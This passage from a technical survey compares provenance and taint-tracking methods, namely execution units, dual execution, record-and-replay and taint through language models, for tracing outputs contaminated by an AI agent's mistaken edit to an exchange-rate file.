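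BEEP needs a few training runs of the program on typical tasks, but not its source code. During these runs, it logs every pass through every loop and the system calls made in each pass. It keeps loops that read input or write output and are either outermost or directly inside an outermost loop. Only nine of Firefox's 25,564 loops qualified. BEEP then modifies the compiled program to make a special system call at the start of each pass through these loops. This call appears in the ordinary system-call log and marks the boundary between units.

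A single request may pass through several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another takes it out and answers it. This transfer happens in memory, so the system-call log doesn't show it. If BEEP treated every use of shared memory as a link, it would connect nearly all the units. For example, every Apache worker updates the same log buffer.

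To find the useful links, BEEP relies on each request having its own block of memory, whereas all requests share the log buffer. During training, it records which units use each allocated block. It keeps an instruction only if that instruction uses a different block in each unit and those blocks carry data between units. In Apache, 31 of 67 candidate instructions passed this test, and BEEP had to log only two of them because the rest duplicated the same links.

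### Units and the exchange rate

How much units help depends on how the report program is organised. If it writes all its files in a single pass, that pass is one unit, and BEEP flags the same four files as the process-file graph. BEEP still helps in the next round, because a new pass starts a new unit. The program writes the new entry in audit.log before it reads any rates in that unit, so BEEP doesn't flag the entry.

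Suppose instead that the program handles each output in its own pass and reads only the files it needs for that output. The unit that writes labels.txt would read customers.csv but not rates.csv, so BEEP would no longer flag labels.txt. BEEP would still flag invoice_usd, because it treats rates.csv as one node. Units would also work well for the program that capitalises 100 files, if each pass reads one file and writes its copy.

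Many programs load a table once and use it for every request. If the report program does this with the rates, each later unit reads the same block of memory. BEEP's training would group those reads with reads of the log buffer and ignore them. The units that write the invoice and the status file would then have no link to rates.csv, so BEEP would miss both contaminated outputs.

| How the report program is organised | Files BEEP would flag | Precision | Recall |
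|---|---|---|---|
| One pass writes all four files | invoice_eur, invoice_usd, labels.txt, status.txt | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| One pass per file, reading only what it needs | invoice_eur, invoice_usd, status.txt | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| One pass per file, with the rates loaded once beforehand | none | undefined | 0/2 |

An investigator could restore the missing links by assuming that every unit depends on everything loaded at the start. In this example, that would flag all four files again.

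In one of Lee and colleagues' tests of BEEP, a colleague playing the attacker broke into a machine and edited the shell's command history, which King and Chen had filtered out of their graphs. Every new shell reads this file at startup, so the ordinary graph grew to 348 processes and 512 files. BEEP's graph had only 4 processes and 1 file, because BEEP found no link between the unit that read the history and the units that started other programs.

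This result makes sense for a command history, which rarely changes what later commands do. But BEEP kept none of the 38 instructions that could have carried data between the shell's units, so if an agent put a wrong folder name in a settings file that the shell loads at startup, BEEP would probably miss the effect on later commands.

### BEEP's and ProTracer's results

Lee and colleagues also picked 100 files at random from a day's use of a laptop and traced each one back to its sources. BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average than those from the ordinary log. Nobody worked out the correct graphs for these files, so we can't tell how many of the removed links were false.

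The staged attacks are better evidence of precision because the researchers knew what had happened. In one, an employee opened three secret files in vim and copied text from one of them into a web page. The ordinary graph linked all three files to 38 network connections. BEEP identified the right file and the single connection used to download the page.

BEEP added less than 1.4% to running time and an average of 12.28% to the size of the log. The 1.4% doesn't include the Linux audit system, which BEEP uses to record system calls. Ma, Zhang and Xu found in *ProTracer* that the audit system alone could add as much as 43%.

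Ma and colleagues' tool, also called ProTracer, replaces the audit system with a lighter recorder and gives each unit a set of tags:

- A unit that reads a file or receives network data gains a tag for that source.
- A unit that writes a file or sends data causes ProTracer to log the output with the unit's current tags.
- A unit that receives data from another unit through memory gains the other unit's tags, if training identified that link.
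- A new unit starts with only a tag for the process itself.

Agent-Warden's rules for reads and writes are similar to ProTracer's, but a process that Agent-Warden has marked stays marked, while ProTracer clears a process's tags whenever the process starts a new unit. ProTracer also saves space by not logging reads within a unit separately. Over a day of simulated use, it logged about 13 MB per machine, 1.28% of what BEEP logged. It added less than 7% to the running time of servers and less than 5% to that of ordinary applications. In five staged incidents, its results matched BEEP's and what the researchers knew had happened.

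ProTracer has two gaps that matter more for an agent's mistakes than for break-ins. It logs the data files that a program reads at startup but has no tag to show which later units used that data. It also ignores writes to log files that a program opens at startup and keeps open, because such a file would connect nearly every unit. If the report program recorded each invoice total in such a log, and another program later added up the totals, ProTracer would miss both the wrong entries and their effect on the sum.

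BEEP also has to be trained on each program, and without that training it treats the whole process as one unit. Agents often write a script, run it once and discard it, so most of their scripts would not be divided into units. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes a method that recovers units on Windows without modifying programs, but the method still has to analyse each program beforehand to build a model of it. Another approach divides programs by higher-level tasks, which requires someone to mark the relevant variables and data structures. Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues (2022) aim to automate that step in *autoMPI*.

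### Tracking variables instead of bytes

In *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications to Data Leakage and Contamination Forensics*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues tag program objects, such as numbers, arrays and the fields of a record. Tagging objects is finer than tagging execution units, which can each handle many objects, but coarser than tagging bytes.

One method does most of its analysis after the program has run. A compiler divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to finish without a branch, and gives each block a number. The running program logs only the numbers of the blocks it enters. An analyser uses this log to reconstruct the sequence of instructions and passes tags from object to object. A system-call log supplies the file names.

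The log doesn't contain the values of variables, so the analyser often can't determine which element of an array the program used, and it treats each array as one object. If the report program keeps its rates in an array, the euro and dollar rates share their tags. Storing them in separate variables wouldn't help, because each input file has only one tag.

When a program reuses memory, the analyser also has to guess whether the old tags still apply. It removes them if new data fills an array from the beginning, but keeps them and marks them as "possible" if the data goes into the middle. If the report program loaded rates.csv and then appended customers.csv to the same array, labels.txt would receive a possible link to the rates, which byte-level tracking would avoid.

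If the two files go into separate arrays, the method flags both invoices but not labels.txt. It misses status.txt because it tracks only data flow. Its precision and recall are both 1/2, the same as for byte-level tracking when all of rates.csv is tagged.

Logging added an average of 4.24% to the running time of server programs, not counting the later analysis. Most byte-level trackers add far more. Xiao and colleagues report that the method correctly identified data flows in two mock investigations, one of a leak and one of contaminated data. The method requires the program's source code, as does the function-level tracing that Stamatogiannakis and colleagues tested.

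### Running the program twice

All the methods so far infer influence from the program's operations. *LDX*, by Kwon, Kim and colleagues, instead changes an input and checks whether the output changes. It starts a second run alongside the original, gives it a slightly different input, and compares what the two runs write.

This is close to the definition of contamination. If the second run received the correct euro rate and everything else stayed the same, LDX would compare O(r₁) with O(r₀). It would find differences only in invoice_eur and status.txt, so precision and recall would both be 2/2.

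The comparison also handles several cases that cause trouble for taint tracking:

- A check that both rates pass doesn't add any false dependencies, because the program continues in the same way in both runs.
- An error that disappears in rounding leaves the invoice identical in both runs, so LDX doesn't flag it.
- A deleted customer reappears in the second run if that run uses the old version of customers.csv. Labels.txt then has an extra label, so LDX flags it.

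To keep everything else the same, the second run normally reuses the results of the original run's system calls instead of reading the clock or the network itself. This avoids much of Cheney's objection that nobody can record the whole computing environment, because the two runs share that environment while the program is running.

A changed input can send the two runs down different paths, which makes their system calls harder to match. Suppose the report program opens and writes an alert file when the euro rate is above the limit, and this happens only in the original run. The original run then makes two system calls that the second run doesn't. If LDX matched calls by their order in each run, it would compare the alert file with status.txt.

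LDX solves this with a counter in each run. Before the program runs, a compiler calculates cnt(n), the largest number of system calls on any path from the start of a function to point n. For code without loops, function calls or recursion,

cnt(n) = max cnt(p) + s(n)

where the maximum covers every point p that can come immediately before n, and s(n) is 1 if n is a system call and 0 otherwise. When the program moves from p to n, it adds cnt(n) − cnt(p) to its counter. In the alert example, the original run adds two for its two extra calls, and the second run adds two for skipping them. Their counters therefore match when they reach the write to status.txt, and LDX compares the right outputs. If one run gets ahead, it waits for the other.

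In loops, LDX makes the runs wait for each other at the end of each pass, then resets their counters to the value at the start of the loop. If only one run makes a call, that call proceeds separately, and LDX copies files where necessary so that the runs don't interfere with each other.

### How well LDX works

Kwon and colleagues tested LDX's alignment on 12 programs, changing each program's input in a way that altered its system calls but not its relevant outputs. In the compression program bzip2, about half the system calls differed between the runs. LDX correctly reported no effect for all 12 programs, while TightLip, an earlier tool that doesn't realign the runs, reported an effect for every one.

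LDX added an average of 6.08% to the running time of 24 programs. It needs a second processor for its second run, and the total computation roughly doubles. By comparison, Kwon and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 6x for libdft.

They also compared how many affected outputs each tool found across 22 programs. For programs with known security holes, they counted sensitive operations inside the program as outputs too.

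| Tool | Affected outputs reported |
|---|---|
| LDX | 340 |
| TaintGrind, a data-flow tracker | 107 |
| libdft | 68 |

Kwon and colleagues say they checked all 340 and found no false positives. The data-flow trackers therefore missed most of the effects LDX found, although the test can't measure how many LDX itself missed. In one example, the researchers changed a setting in source code they were compiling with gcc, an edit an agent could easily make, and gcc left out a file it would otherwise have included. The setting affected the output through a comparison, so neither data-flow tracker connected the two.

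However, LDX as published makes a small "off-by-one" change to the input rather than restoring the correct value. It does this to detect what Kwon and colleagues call strong causality, where any change to the input would change the output. They exclude weak causality, where many inputs lead to the same output, because an attacker could learn little from it.

Status.txt is a case of weak causality, since millions of possible rates lead to "high". If LDX changed the agent's rate from 1.804200 to 1.804201, the word would still be "high", and the amount for a balance of 200 would still be 360.84. To find contaminated outputs, the second run would need to use the file as it was before the agent wrote to it. That seems a natural extension of LDX, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test it.

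Some randomness also remains because when two threads use the same memory without coordinating, the order of their accesses can differ between the runs and change the output. Kwon and colleagues ran five multithreaded programs 100 times each. For three of them, the number of affected outputs was always the same. It varied slightly for the video encoder x264, which reports its own speed, and ranged from 813 to 834 for axel, which downloads files from the internet.

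Timing is a bigger problem for an investigator, because the two runs happen together and someone must choose which input to change before anyone knows it is wrong. A system could automate this choice by giving the second run the previous version of any file an agent has edited. It would also have to save the second run's outputs, because a bookkeeping program that reads the invoice the next day would need both the wrong version and the correct one.

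LDX changes all the chosen inputs at once, which suits someone who wants to undo all of an agent's edits together. Finding which edit caused a particular error would take more runs. LDX also needs source code. Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018) use dual execution to build models of how programs behave, then apply the models to ordinary system-call logs. This avoids a second run during normal use, but the result is an inference from a model rather than a direct test of the particular write.

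### When coarse tracking can be as precise as fine tracking

Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* that coarse-grained control need not be less precise than fine-grained control, contrary to what researchers long believed. This seems to contradict much of the comparison so far. Information-flow control labels data and stops a program before it can, for example, send secret data to a public destination. Operating systems usually use one label for a whole process or thread, while programming languages often label each value.

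Vassena and colleagues defined a small programming language for each method and showed how to translate programs from either language into the other. The translated program behaves the same way and keeps the same security guarantee. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Agda.

The translation from fine to coarse relies on an operation called toLabeled, which limits how far a label spreads. When a program runs part of its work inside a toLabeled block, anything it reads there raises the label inside the block. The result leaves with that label attached, and the rest of the program continues with its earlier label.

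In the exchange-rate example, the program could calculate the euro invoice in one block, choose the word for status.txt in a second and prepare the address labels in a third. Only the first two blocks would read the euro rate, so only their results would carry its label. The word "high" would carry it because the comparison happened inside the block that chose the word. Coarse labels can therefore be precise if the program divides its work into small enough blocks.

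The proof makes several assumptions:

- The coarse system has an operation such as toLabeled.
- The translation can rewrite the program's source code.
- The input values already have separate labels, so the euro and dollar rates don't share one.
- The security guarantee ignores what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. If the agent's wrong rate made the program run forever, the guarantee wouldn't cover the missing reports.

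Equal precision also doesn't mean that either method finds exactly the contaminated outputs, since both track dependence and not actual change.

Because of these assumptions, the result doesn't improve process-file graphs of existing programs. An ordinary program has no toLabeled blocks, and its system calls don't show where one calculation ends and another begins. Even if someone marked those boundaries, code in one part could still read memory left by another. BEEP tries to find suitable boundaries in existing programs, but the rates table shows the effect of data crossing them in ways its training doesn't account for. Vassena and colleagues describe their translation as a naive algorithm for dividing programs, and it works on their small language, not on C or Python.

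A developer could get much of the benefit by splitting the report program into four programs, one for each output, and storing each exchange rate in its own file. A process-file graph would then flag only invoice_eur and status.txt, with precision and recall of 2/2. This would be a lot of work for a large existing program, but it may be more practical for new scripts, including those that agents write, if each does one job and reads only the files it needs.

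## Recording at run time and tracking bytes later

Record and replay lets an investigator choose which source to track after an error is found. A recorder logs a program's inputs as it runs, which adds little overhead. If someone later finds that the euro rate is wrong, the investigator repeats the run from the log with byte-level tracking switched on. Without a recording, byte-level trackers and LDX require someone to choose what to follow before anyone knows about the error, or to track everything in every run.

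This works because a processor that executes the same instructions on the same data gets the same results. A second run can differ from the first only if something outside the program differs, such as the contents of a file, the time, a random number or the order in which threads take turns, so the recorder only needs to log these events, not the millions of instructions between them.

### Arnold

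*Eidetic Systems* (Devecsery, Chow and colleagues, 2014) describes Arnold, which later tools of this kind build on. An earlier tool, Aftersight, also moved slow analysis into a replay, but it recorded an entire virtual machine. Arnold records programs separately, so an investigator can replay one program without the others.

Arnold's modified Linux kernel logs the order and results of system calls, the arrival of signals, and clock readings. A modified C library logs the order in which threads use locks. Processes that share writable memory form a replay group, which Arnold replays together. Arnold also records which system call wrote which bytes of every file, so its links between programs are finer than those in a process-file graph.

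Suppose the report program and the agent both ran under Arnold. The investigation could go as follows:

- The agent's editing tool may have rewritten all 4,000 bytes of rates.csv. Arnold can regenerate the previous version even if nobody kept a copy, so the investigator compares the two and selects bytes 1,208 to 1,215.
- Arnold looks up which later system calls read those bytes and finds the report program's.
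- It replays the report program, tags the 8 bytes as they arrive and notes which output bytes receive the tag.
- It looks up which programs read those output bytes and repeats the process for each of them.

The investigator also chooses the propagation rules at this point. Arnold calls a set of rules a linkage function and offers four, each of which finds everything the previous one does. With only the 8 wrong bytes tagged, and assuming that the program uses whole numbers and calculates the digits it prints, they should give these results:

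| Linkage function | What counts as influence | Files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | copying a value | none |
| Data flow | also calculating with a value | invoice_eur |
| Index | also using a value to look something up | invoice_eur |
| Control flow | also deciding which instructions run | invoice_eur, probably status.txt |

An investigator who chose data flow and missed status.txt can rerun the query under broader rules if the run was recorded, but not if it was only tracked live. Outputs that appear only under control flow are most likely to include false dependencies, so it probably makes sense to check those by hand.

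Devecsery and colleagues tested a case much like the euro rate. A researcher had put a wrong citation in full.bib, a bibliography file that several papers shared, and wanted to know where it had gone. A query using the index linkage found the papers that contained the citation, a second bibliography into which the researcher had pasted it, a shorter bibliography that a Python script had generated, and an email with one of the papers attached. Unlike a process-file graph, the query didn't flag papers that used full.bib but not the wrong citation.

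The researchers report no false positives for this query. A query in the opposite direction, from a printed citation back to its source, returned four false positives, including a font file and a shared library.

The recorded work in the forward query originally took 30 seconds. Replaying it took only 1.6 seconds, because a replay skips the time a program spends waiting for its user and most of the time it spends waiting for the disk. With Pin attached and almost no instrumentation, the replay took 80 seconds, and the full query took 111, so most of the delay came from Pin rather than the tags.

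A long-running program could take much longer to replay, because Arnold's only checkpoint for a replay group is from when the program started. A report program that had run for weeks would have to repeat all its calculations up to the time it read the wrong rate.

### Why the log stays small

Four of the researchers used Arnold on their own workstations for 16 to 25 days. Arnold stored 0.8 to 2.6 GB a day, so a 4 TB disk would last at least four years. HardTaint's trace grows far faster because it records the path the program took, which Arnold instead reproduces during replay.

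Arnold also omits whatever it can predict. A successful "write" call usually returns the number of bytes the program asked to write, so Arnold logs the result only when it differs. It saves a file's contents the first time a program reads the file after a change, and later reads refer to the saved copy. In the exchange-rate example, it would store the wrong version of rates.csv once, however many times the report program read it. On eight test workloads, these and other measures, including ordinary compression, made the logs 411 times smaller on average, compared with 6 times for ordinary compression alone.

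On a machine with one disk, Arnold's recording increased running time by less than 12% in all but two tests. The largest increase was for checking out a large source code repository, which took about twice as long because Arnold saved all the incoming data a second time. With a separate disk for the logs, recording increased running time by less than 8% in all but one test.

A log that can reproduce everything a program did also contains every password and private message the program handled. Devecsery and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive parts of the log with a stub that produces the same output, but nobody could then trace data through that part.

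### How Rain narrows the search

Replaying every program with byte-level tracking would take far too long on a busy machine. Rain, a 2017 system that Ji, Lee and colleagues, in *Rain*, built on Arnold's recorder, uses a process-file graph to decide which replays are necessary. It works in five steps:

- Rain logs the system calls of every program that starts, along with the other inputs a replay needs, and sends the logs to a second machine.
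- The second machine builds a process-file graph from the system calls.
- The investigator chooses a starting point, such as a file that no longer matches its original. Rain follows the arrows from there and discards everything they don't reach.
- Rain checks the order of reads and writes within each remaining process. If a process finished writing an output before it first read the suspect file, the file can't have influenced that output, so Rain doesn't need to replay the process for that pair.
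- Rain replays what is left with byte-level tracking. It runs quickly up to the first relevant read, tags the data and stops after the last relevant write.

The fourth step would clear audit.log in the report program's first round. In the next round, Rain would have to replay the program to show that the new entry contains nothing from the rates.

In an example from Ji and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a spreadsheet, agreement.csv. A budgeting script reads it and writes a budget and a production plan. A document editor then uses the budget to produce a season report. The process-file graph links all three documents to the spreadsheet.

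Rain first replays the script with the spreadsheet's data tagged and keeps only the outputs that receive tags. If the budget is one of them, Rain replays the editor with the budget's data tagged and checks the season report for tags. If the budget has no tags, Rain can skip the editor, unless tampered data could have reached it another way.

Rain's prototype links two files if even one byte passes from the first to the second. If the investigator started from rates.csv, Rain would therefore flag invoice_usd as well as invoice_eur. If a mailing program then read invoice_eur and used only the customers' names, Rain would wrongly flag the mailing list too. The list contains nothing from the rates, but Rain tags the whole invoice when it replays the mailing program. An optional feature avoids this by keeping each byte's tags in a separate file between replays, much as CloudFence does, but it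 makes tracking slower.

It is also unclear whether Rain would flag status.txt. Ji and colleagues say that their tracker follows control flow, but they attribute this to "indirect branch dependency". An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program calculates, whereas comparing a rate with a limit normally compiles to a conditional branch. If Rain follows the comparison, its precision on the example is 2/3 and its recall is 2/2. If not, both are 1/2. Arnold could do better here because its queries can start from 8 bytes instead of a whole file.

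### Rain's results

Ji and colleagues tested Rain on five attacks while ordinary programs such as Firefox ran in the background. One was a staged version of the spreadsheet attack, in which a compromised browser extension also stole files. The other four came from exercises in a US military research programme. The researchers ran three queries for each attack. The queries that trace forward are the closest to an investigation of an agent's mistake, and they gave these results:

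| Attack | Length of recording | Nodes in the full graph | Nodes after the graph search | Nodes after replay | False links before replay | False links after replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered spreadsheet | 3 h 2 min | 19,634 | 1,822 | 46 | 55.6% | 0% |
| Network scan | 2 h 38 min | 12,892 | 1,234 | 86 | 84.7% | 13.0% |
| Screenshots | 1 h 13 min | 7,327 | 895 | 72 | 82.1% | 0% |
| Camera | 39 min | 5,308 | 589 | 59 | 29.8% | 0% |
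| Microphone | 30 min | 4,909 | 415 | 31 | 48.2% | 0% |

Across the 15 queries, the process-file graph's false-positive rate ranged from 29.3% to 90.5%. Replay reduced it to 0% in 13 of them. The other two were the network-scan queries, where the rate fell to 13.0% for the forward query and 23.4% for the backward one. Ji and colleagues attribute the remaining false positives to overtainting through control flow. In that attack, a program saves the machine's network settings and then uses them to decide which neighbouring machines to scan.

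The remaining errors are larger than they look. The researchers calculate each rate by dividing the false links by all the links that would exist if every output depended on every earlier input. In the network scan's forward query, 84.7% of these possible links were false, so only 15.3% were true. If replay kept all the true links and left false ones amounting to 13.0% of the same total, then

precision = 15.3 / (15.3 + 13.0) ≈ 54%

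The same calculation gives about 56% for the backward query. Nearly half the links Rain reported in these two queries would then have been false.

### How the researchers decided which links were true

Researchers can't measure a taint tracker's accuracy against its own output. If Rain misses the link from rates.csv to status.txt and the researchers take its result as correct, they will conclude that the process-file graph included the link by mistake and that replay corrected it. They would then overestimate how much Rain improves on the graph.

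Ji and colleagues don't describe an independent list of true links. They must have inspected some links themselves, because treating Rain's output as the truth would have given a rate of 0% every time, and they report examining the two queries that still had errors. They also knew the main steps of each attack, but those steps account for only a few of the hundreds of links in each graph. The paper gives no rate for missed dependencies.

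The results are good evidence that replay removes a large share of a process-file graph's links, but weaker evidence that it removes only false ones. The citation query is easier to check because anyone can search a paper for the wrong reference, but it is a single case.

### What recording and replay cost

On SPEC CPU2006, Rain's recording increased running time by an average of 3.22%, similar to recorders that log only system calls. On a set of multithreaded programs running on four cores, the average was 5.35%, and all the programs replayed correctly. The overhead was higher, up to 50%, for work that reads or writes a lot of data, such as copying source code, downloading a video or compiling a library. Rain stored 2.5 to 4 GB a day for a desktop computer.

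An investigator pays for the byte-level tracking later. Ji and colleagues timed one query per attack, in each case one that checked whether and how two chosen points were connected:

| Attack | Process groups between the two points | Groups replayed with tracking | Time for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered spreadsheet | 720 | 34 | 3,080 s |
| Network scan | 138 | 13 | 1,460 s |
| Screenshots | 99 | 5 | 380 s |
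| Camera | 141 | 19 | 1,083 s |
| Microphone | 310 | 11 | 988 s |

Rain replayed 82 of the 1,408 groups, or 5.8%. The longest query, which traced a stolen file to the attacker's server, took about 51 minutes for a three-hour recording. The other queries took between 9% and 55% of the length of their recordings.

These times assume that all the replays run at once, so each query lasts as long as its slowest replay plus the search of the graph. The queries would take longer on a machine that could run only a few replays at a time. The researchers didn't publish times for the forward queries. Those may be slower, because a forward query has no second point to limit the search and one program's replay has to finish before the next program to replay can be identified.

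### Tracing data between machines

Rain treats every other computer as a black box. If the report program sent invoice_eur to a bookkeeping program on another machine, Rain would lose track of the rate there, even if it were recording both machines. Replaying the two programs together would solve this but be slow, because when programs exchange messages in both directions, each replay has to keep waiting for tags from the other.

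*Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem with RTAG, an extension of Rain. RTAG gives every byte that enters a program a temporary label and tracks only those labels during the replay. One replay might show that byte 40 of a network message came from byte 1,208 of rates.csv. Another, running at the same time, might show that a ledger entry came from byte 40 of the message. RTAG then joins the two results in a database, so neither replay has to wait for the other.

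Each byte needs a name that is unique across all the machines so that the results can be combined. RTAG uses a 208-bit name made up of the network card's address (48 bits), the file's number, storage device and creation time (128 bits) and the position in the file (32 bits). It adds a version number that goes up with each write, so it can distinguish the wrong euro rate from the corrected one later written over it.

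Copying such long names through every instruction would take a lot of memory, so RTAG uses short temporary labels instead. The log shows how many bytes RTAG will tag in each replay, and for n bytes, each label needs only ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits. For all 4,000 bytes of rates.csv, each label needs 12 bits, which RTAG would store in 2 bytes, while DataTracker uses 8 bytes for each position. In the researchers' tests, total memory use was 10% to 50% lower than with DataTracker and 30% to 90% lower than with Dytan.

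RTAG also has to match the bytes one machine sends with those another receives. For TCP, it only needs to count the bytes, because TCP delivers them in order. UDP can lose messages, so RTAG adds a four-byte number to each one. The paper's abstract reports a loss of network capacity of less than 0.05%, but its detailed measurements show 0.8% for 512-byte messages, roughly what four extra bytes in 512 would cause.

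The tests covered file theft through a shared code repository, four attacks on web applications and a malicious file that spread across 12 machines. Running the replays in parallel took 64% to 92% less time than running them one after another. In the code-repository attack, tracing a password file forward took 95 seconds. Recording added an average overhead of 4.84% on SPEC CPU2006 and at most 50% on tests with heavy input and output.

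Ji and colleagues report that RTAG's data flows matched the known facts of the attack in every query; they had set up the attacks themselves. This is a better check than relying on the tracker's own output, but they don't explain how they compiled the list of correct flows or whether an extra flow would have lowered the score.

### Running replay on an agent's machine

Agents work on 64-bit machines, but Rain's tests used a 32-bit version of Ubuntu Linux from 2012. RTAG also supports the 64-bit version of that release, so the method isn't limited to 32-bit programs. Both systems still depend on kernel changes that someone would have to adapt to current Linux releases.

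A separate recorder, rr, runs on unmodified Linux kernels. Developers use it every day to debug programs as large as Firefox and LibreOffice. According to *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), both recording and replay slow important workloads by less than a factor of two. This overhead is much higher than Rain's 3.22%. At the time, rr also could not run on ARM processors. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) adds that the overhead is low for programs that don't use much parallelism, so rr might considerably slow an agent that compiles code or runs tests on many cores.

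A replay can also take a different path from the original run if the program has data races, in which two threads use the same memory without a lock. Arnold logs the order in which threads use locks, which doesn't capture these races. When a replay diverges, Arnold runs a tool that finds the race and adds instructions to record its outcome in future. Devecsery and colleagues found few such races in the programs they used every day. Races may be more common in code an agent has just written, and the fix only helps later runs, not the one someone wants to investigate.

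Graphics processors are probably a bigger obstacle. They can write results directly into a program's memory, and Arnold's log of system calls, signals and locks doesn't include those writes. Pin follows only the main processor's instructions, so tags would stop at the graphics processor even if the replay worked. Most agents avoid this problem because their language model runs on a provider's computers and its replies arrive over the network, where the recorder logs them like any other input. For a model that runs locally, an investigator could record the model's server as if it were another machine and track only the programs that use its replies.

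### Replaying the agent itself

Several recording systems from 2026 work at a higher level than system calls. They save the agent's exchanges with its model and with its tools, which are programs or functions that the model can request to run. Repeating a run requires the saved model replies, because the model may answer differently if queried again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that even a fixed seed, the number that starts a random process, doesn't guarantee the same reply.

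*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer has marked. During a replay, the tool can reuse the recorded outputs for some of these steps and run the others live with new code. In tests on six recorded failures, including a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file, full replays were identical in all 20 repetitions. However, the researchers replaced the language models with simple simulations that always give the same answer, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how it would perform with a real model.

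Chronicle records a tool's inputs and outputs but not what happens inside it. If the agent ran the report program as a tool, the record might contain only the command and a completion message, without the contents of rates.csv or the four output files. Chawla and Koul warn that replay is faithful only if a tool's output depends entirely on its recorded input, which rules out tools that read a clock or a database. Chronicle also can't record tool calls that run in parallel. Its record could identify the tool call that wrote the wrong rate, but tracing the rate from there would require recording the programs themselves.

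Running tools live during a replay can also prevent it from finishing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested a recorder that saved every model reply. It supplied all the replies from the record in all 10 scenarios, but it ran the tools again, and only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools completed. A follow-up from October, *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a version that also supplies recorded results for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools.

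Because a replay supplies every result from the record, it repeats the run with the wrong rate in it. It can show where the rate went but not what the outputs would have been without it. To test for contamination directly, the investigator would have to restore the correct rate and let the program continue, and the program might then make system calls that have no recorded result. LDX handles this kind of divergence while a program runs. Combining its method with a recording would let the investigator compare O(r₁) with O(r₀) after finding the error. Devecsery and colleagues didn't test this combination with Arnold, nor did Ji and colleagues with Rain or RTAG.

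Replaying an agent raises the same problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a fixed list of recorded responses isn't enough if the agent makes different calls during replay, so the replay needs a rule for calls that have no match. Chronicle stops with an error if the number of calls to a recorded boundary changes. In NovaFabric's experimental "intervention" mode for counterfactual replays, an edited model reply reaches the program as it runs again, but an edited tool result, such as a corrected exchange rate, changes only the saved record.

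## When contaminated data passes through a language model

Suppose that, the day after the report program ran, someone asks an agent to send a payment reminder to a euro customer and to write a script that prints the address labels. In a new session, the agent reads invoice_eur and labels.txt and passes both to its language model. The model writes two things:

- an e-mail that gives the customer's name and the amount due, 360.84 euros
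- print_labels.py, a script that sends labels.txt to the printer

The correct rate would have given 216.84 euros, so the e-mail is contaminated. The script needs only the name of the labels file, so we assume the model would have written the same script with the correct rate.

A process-file graph flags both, because the agent's process read invoice_eur before it wrote either of them. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/1. Agent-Warden would give the same result. Cui and colleagues don't claim that it follows bytes or recovers the model's intent. A byte-level tracker would have to follow the invoice through the model to do better.

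### What happens to the tags

Most agents use a model on a provider's computers. The agent program copies the invoice into a request, tags included, and sends it over the network. The reply arrives through a system call, and libdft leaves it untagged by default, so neither the e-mail nor the script has tags from the invoice. RTAG could connect the two machines, but only if the provider also recorded activity on its own machine. A developer could have the tracker copy every tag from the request to the reply, but that would flag both the e-mail and the script, as the process-file graph does.

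Running the model locally keeps all the calculations on one machine. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, information moves from one token's position to another's only through an operation called attention. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, give the standard formula. Written with a score sₜᵢ for how relevant token i is to position t, and with vᵢ for numbers calculated from token i, it is

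oₜ = Σ aₜᵢvᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σ exp(sₜⱼ)

Both sums run over all tokens up to position t. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token contributes at least a little. Under the usual rule for arithmetic, the result therefore takes the tags of all those tokens:

T(oₜ) = T(v₁) ∪ T(v₂) ∪ … ∪ T(vₜ)

The first token of the reply would carry tags from both files. Each new token joins the context for the next one, so the script would carry the euro rate's tags too. Some layers limit attention to a window of recent tokens, but tags can still spread beyond that window over successive layers.

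Whether taint tags reach the model's output depends on the tracker's rules. The program running the model uses each token's number to look up its embedding, a list of numbers, in an untagged table. To produce output, it compares the scores of possible next tokens, picks one and looks up its text in another table. A tracker that doesn't propagate tags through addresses or branches, such as libdft, would lose them at the first lookup, while one that propagates them through both would tag everything.

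| Method | Outputs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-file graph | e-mail, script | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Byte-level tracking, remote model | none | undefined | 0/1 |
| Byte-level tracking, local model, addresses and branches ignored | none | undefined | 0/1 |
| Byte-level tracking, local model, addresses and branches followed | e-mail, script | 1/2 | 1/1 |

These results are inferred from how models and trackers work. Nobody seems to have published a test of a byte-level tracker on a language model, and such a test would also need rules for floating-point numbers and, usually, for a graphics processor. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that existing methods for tracking security labels suffer from "severe taint explosion" because any input token may influence any output token.

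### How much of its input a model uses

Tagging a model's whole reply as contaminated is a mistake only if some of the input doesn't affect the reply. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took prompt templates from open-source programs, filled the gaps with plausible values and gave the prompts to four small open models. They then checked whether the output copied each value, transformed it or reflected a decision based on it. Between 12% and 14% of the values didn't reach the output in any of these ways.

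A tracker that linked every input to the output would thus have been right at least 86% of the time, much better than the word "explosion" implies. But each prompt in the study had only one output, while an agent session can read dozens of files and write many others. Linking every input to every output in such a session would probably produce a larger share of false links.

Attention weights alone can't identify the false links. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use. They also construct a case where changing a value flips the output even though the attention on it is only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Their tool, also called Sightline, therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. When they set it to miss about 1% of true links, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. It can also analyse a closed model's reply by running the recorded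 prompt and reply through an open model.

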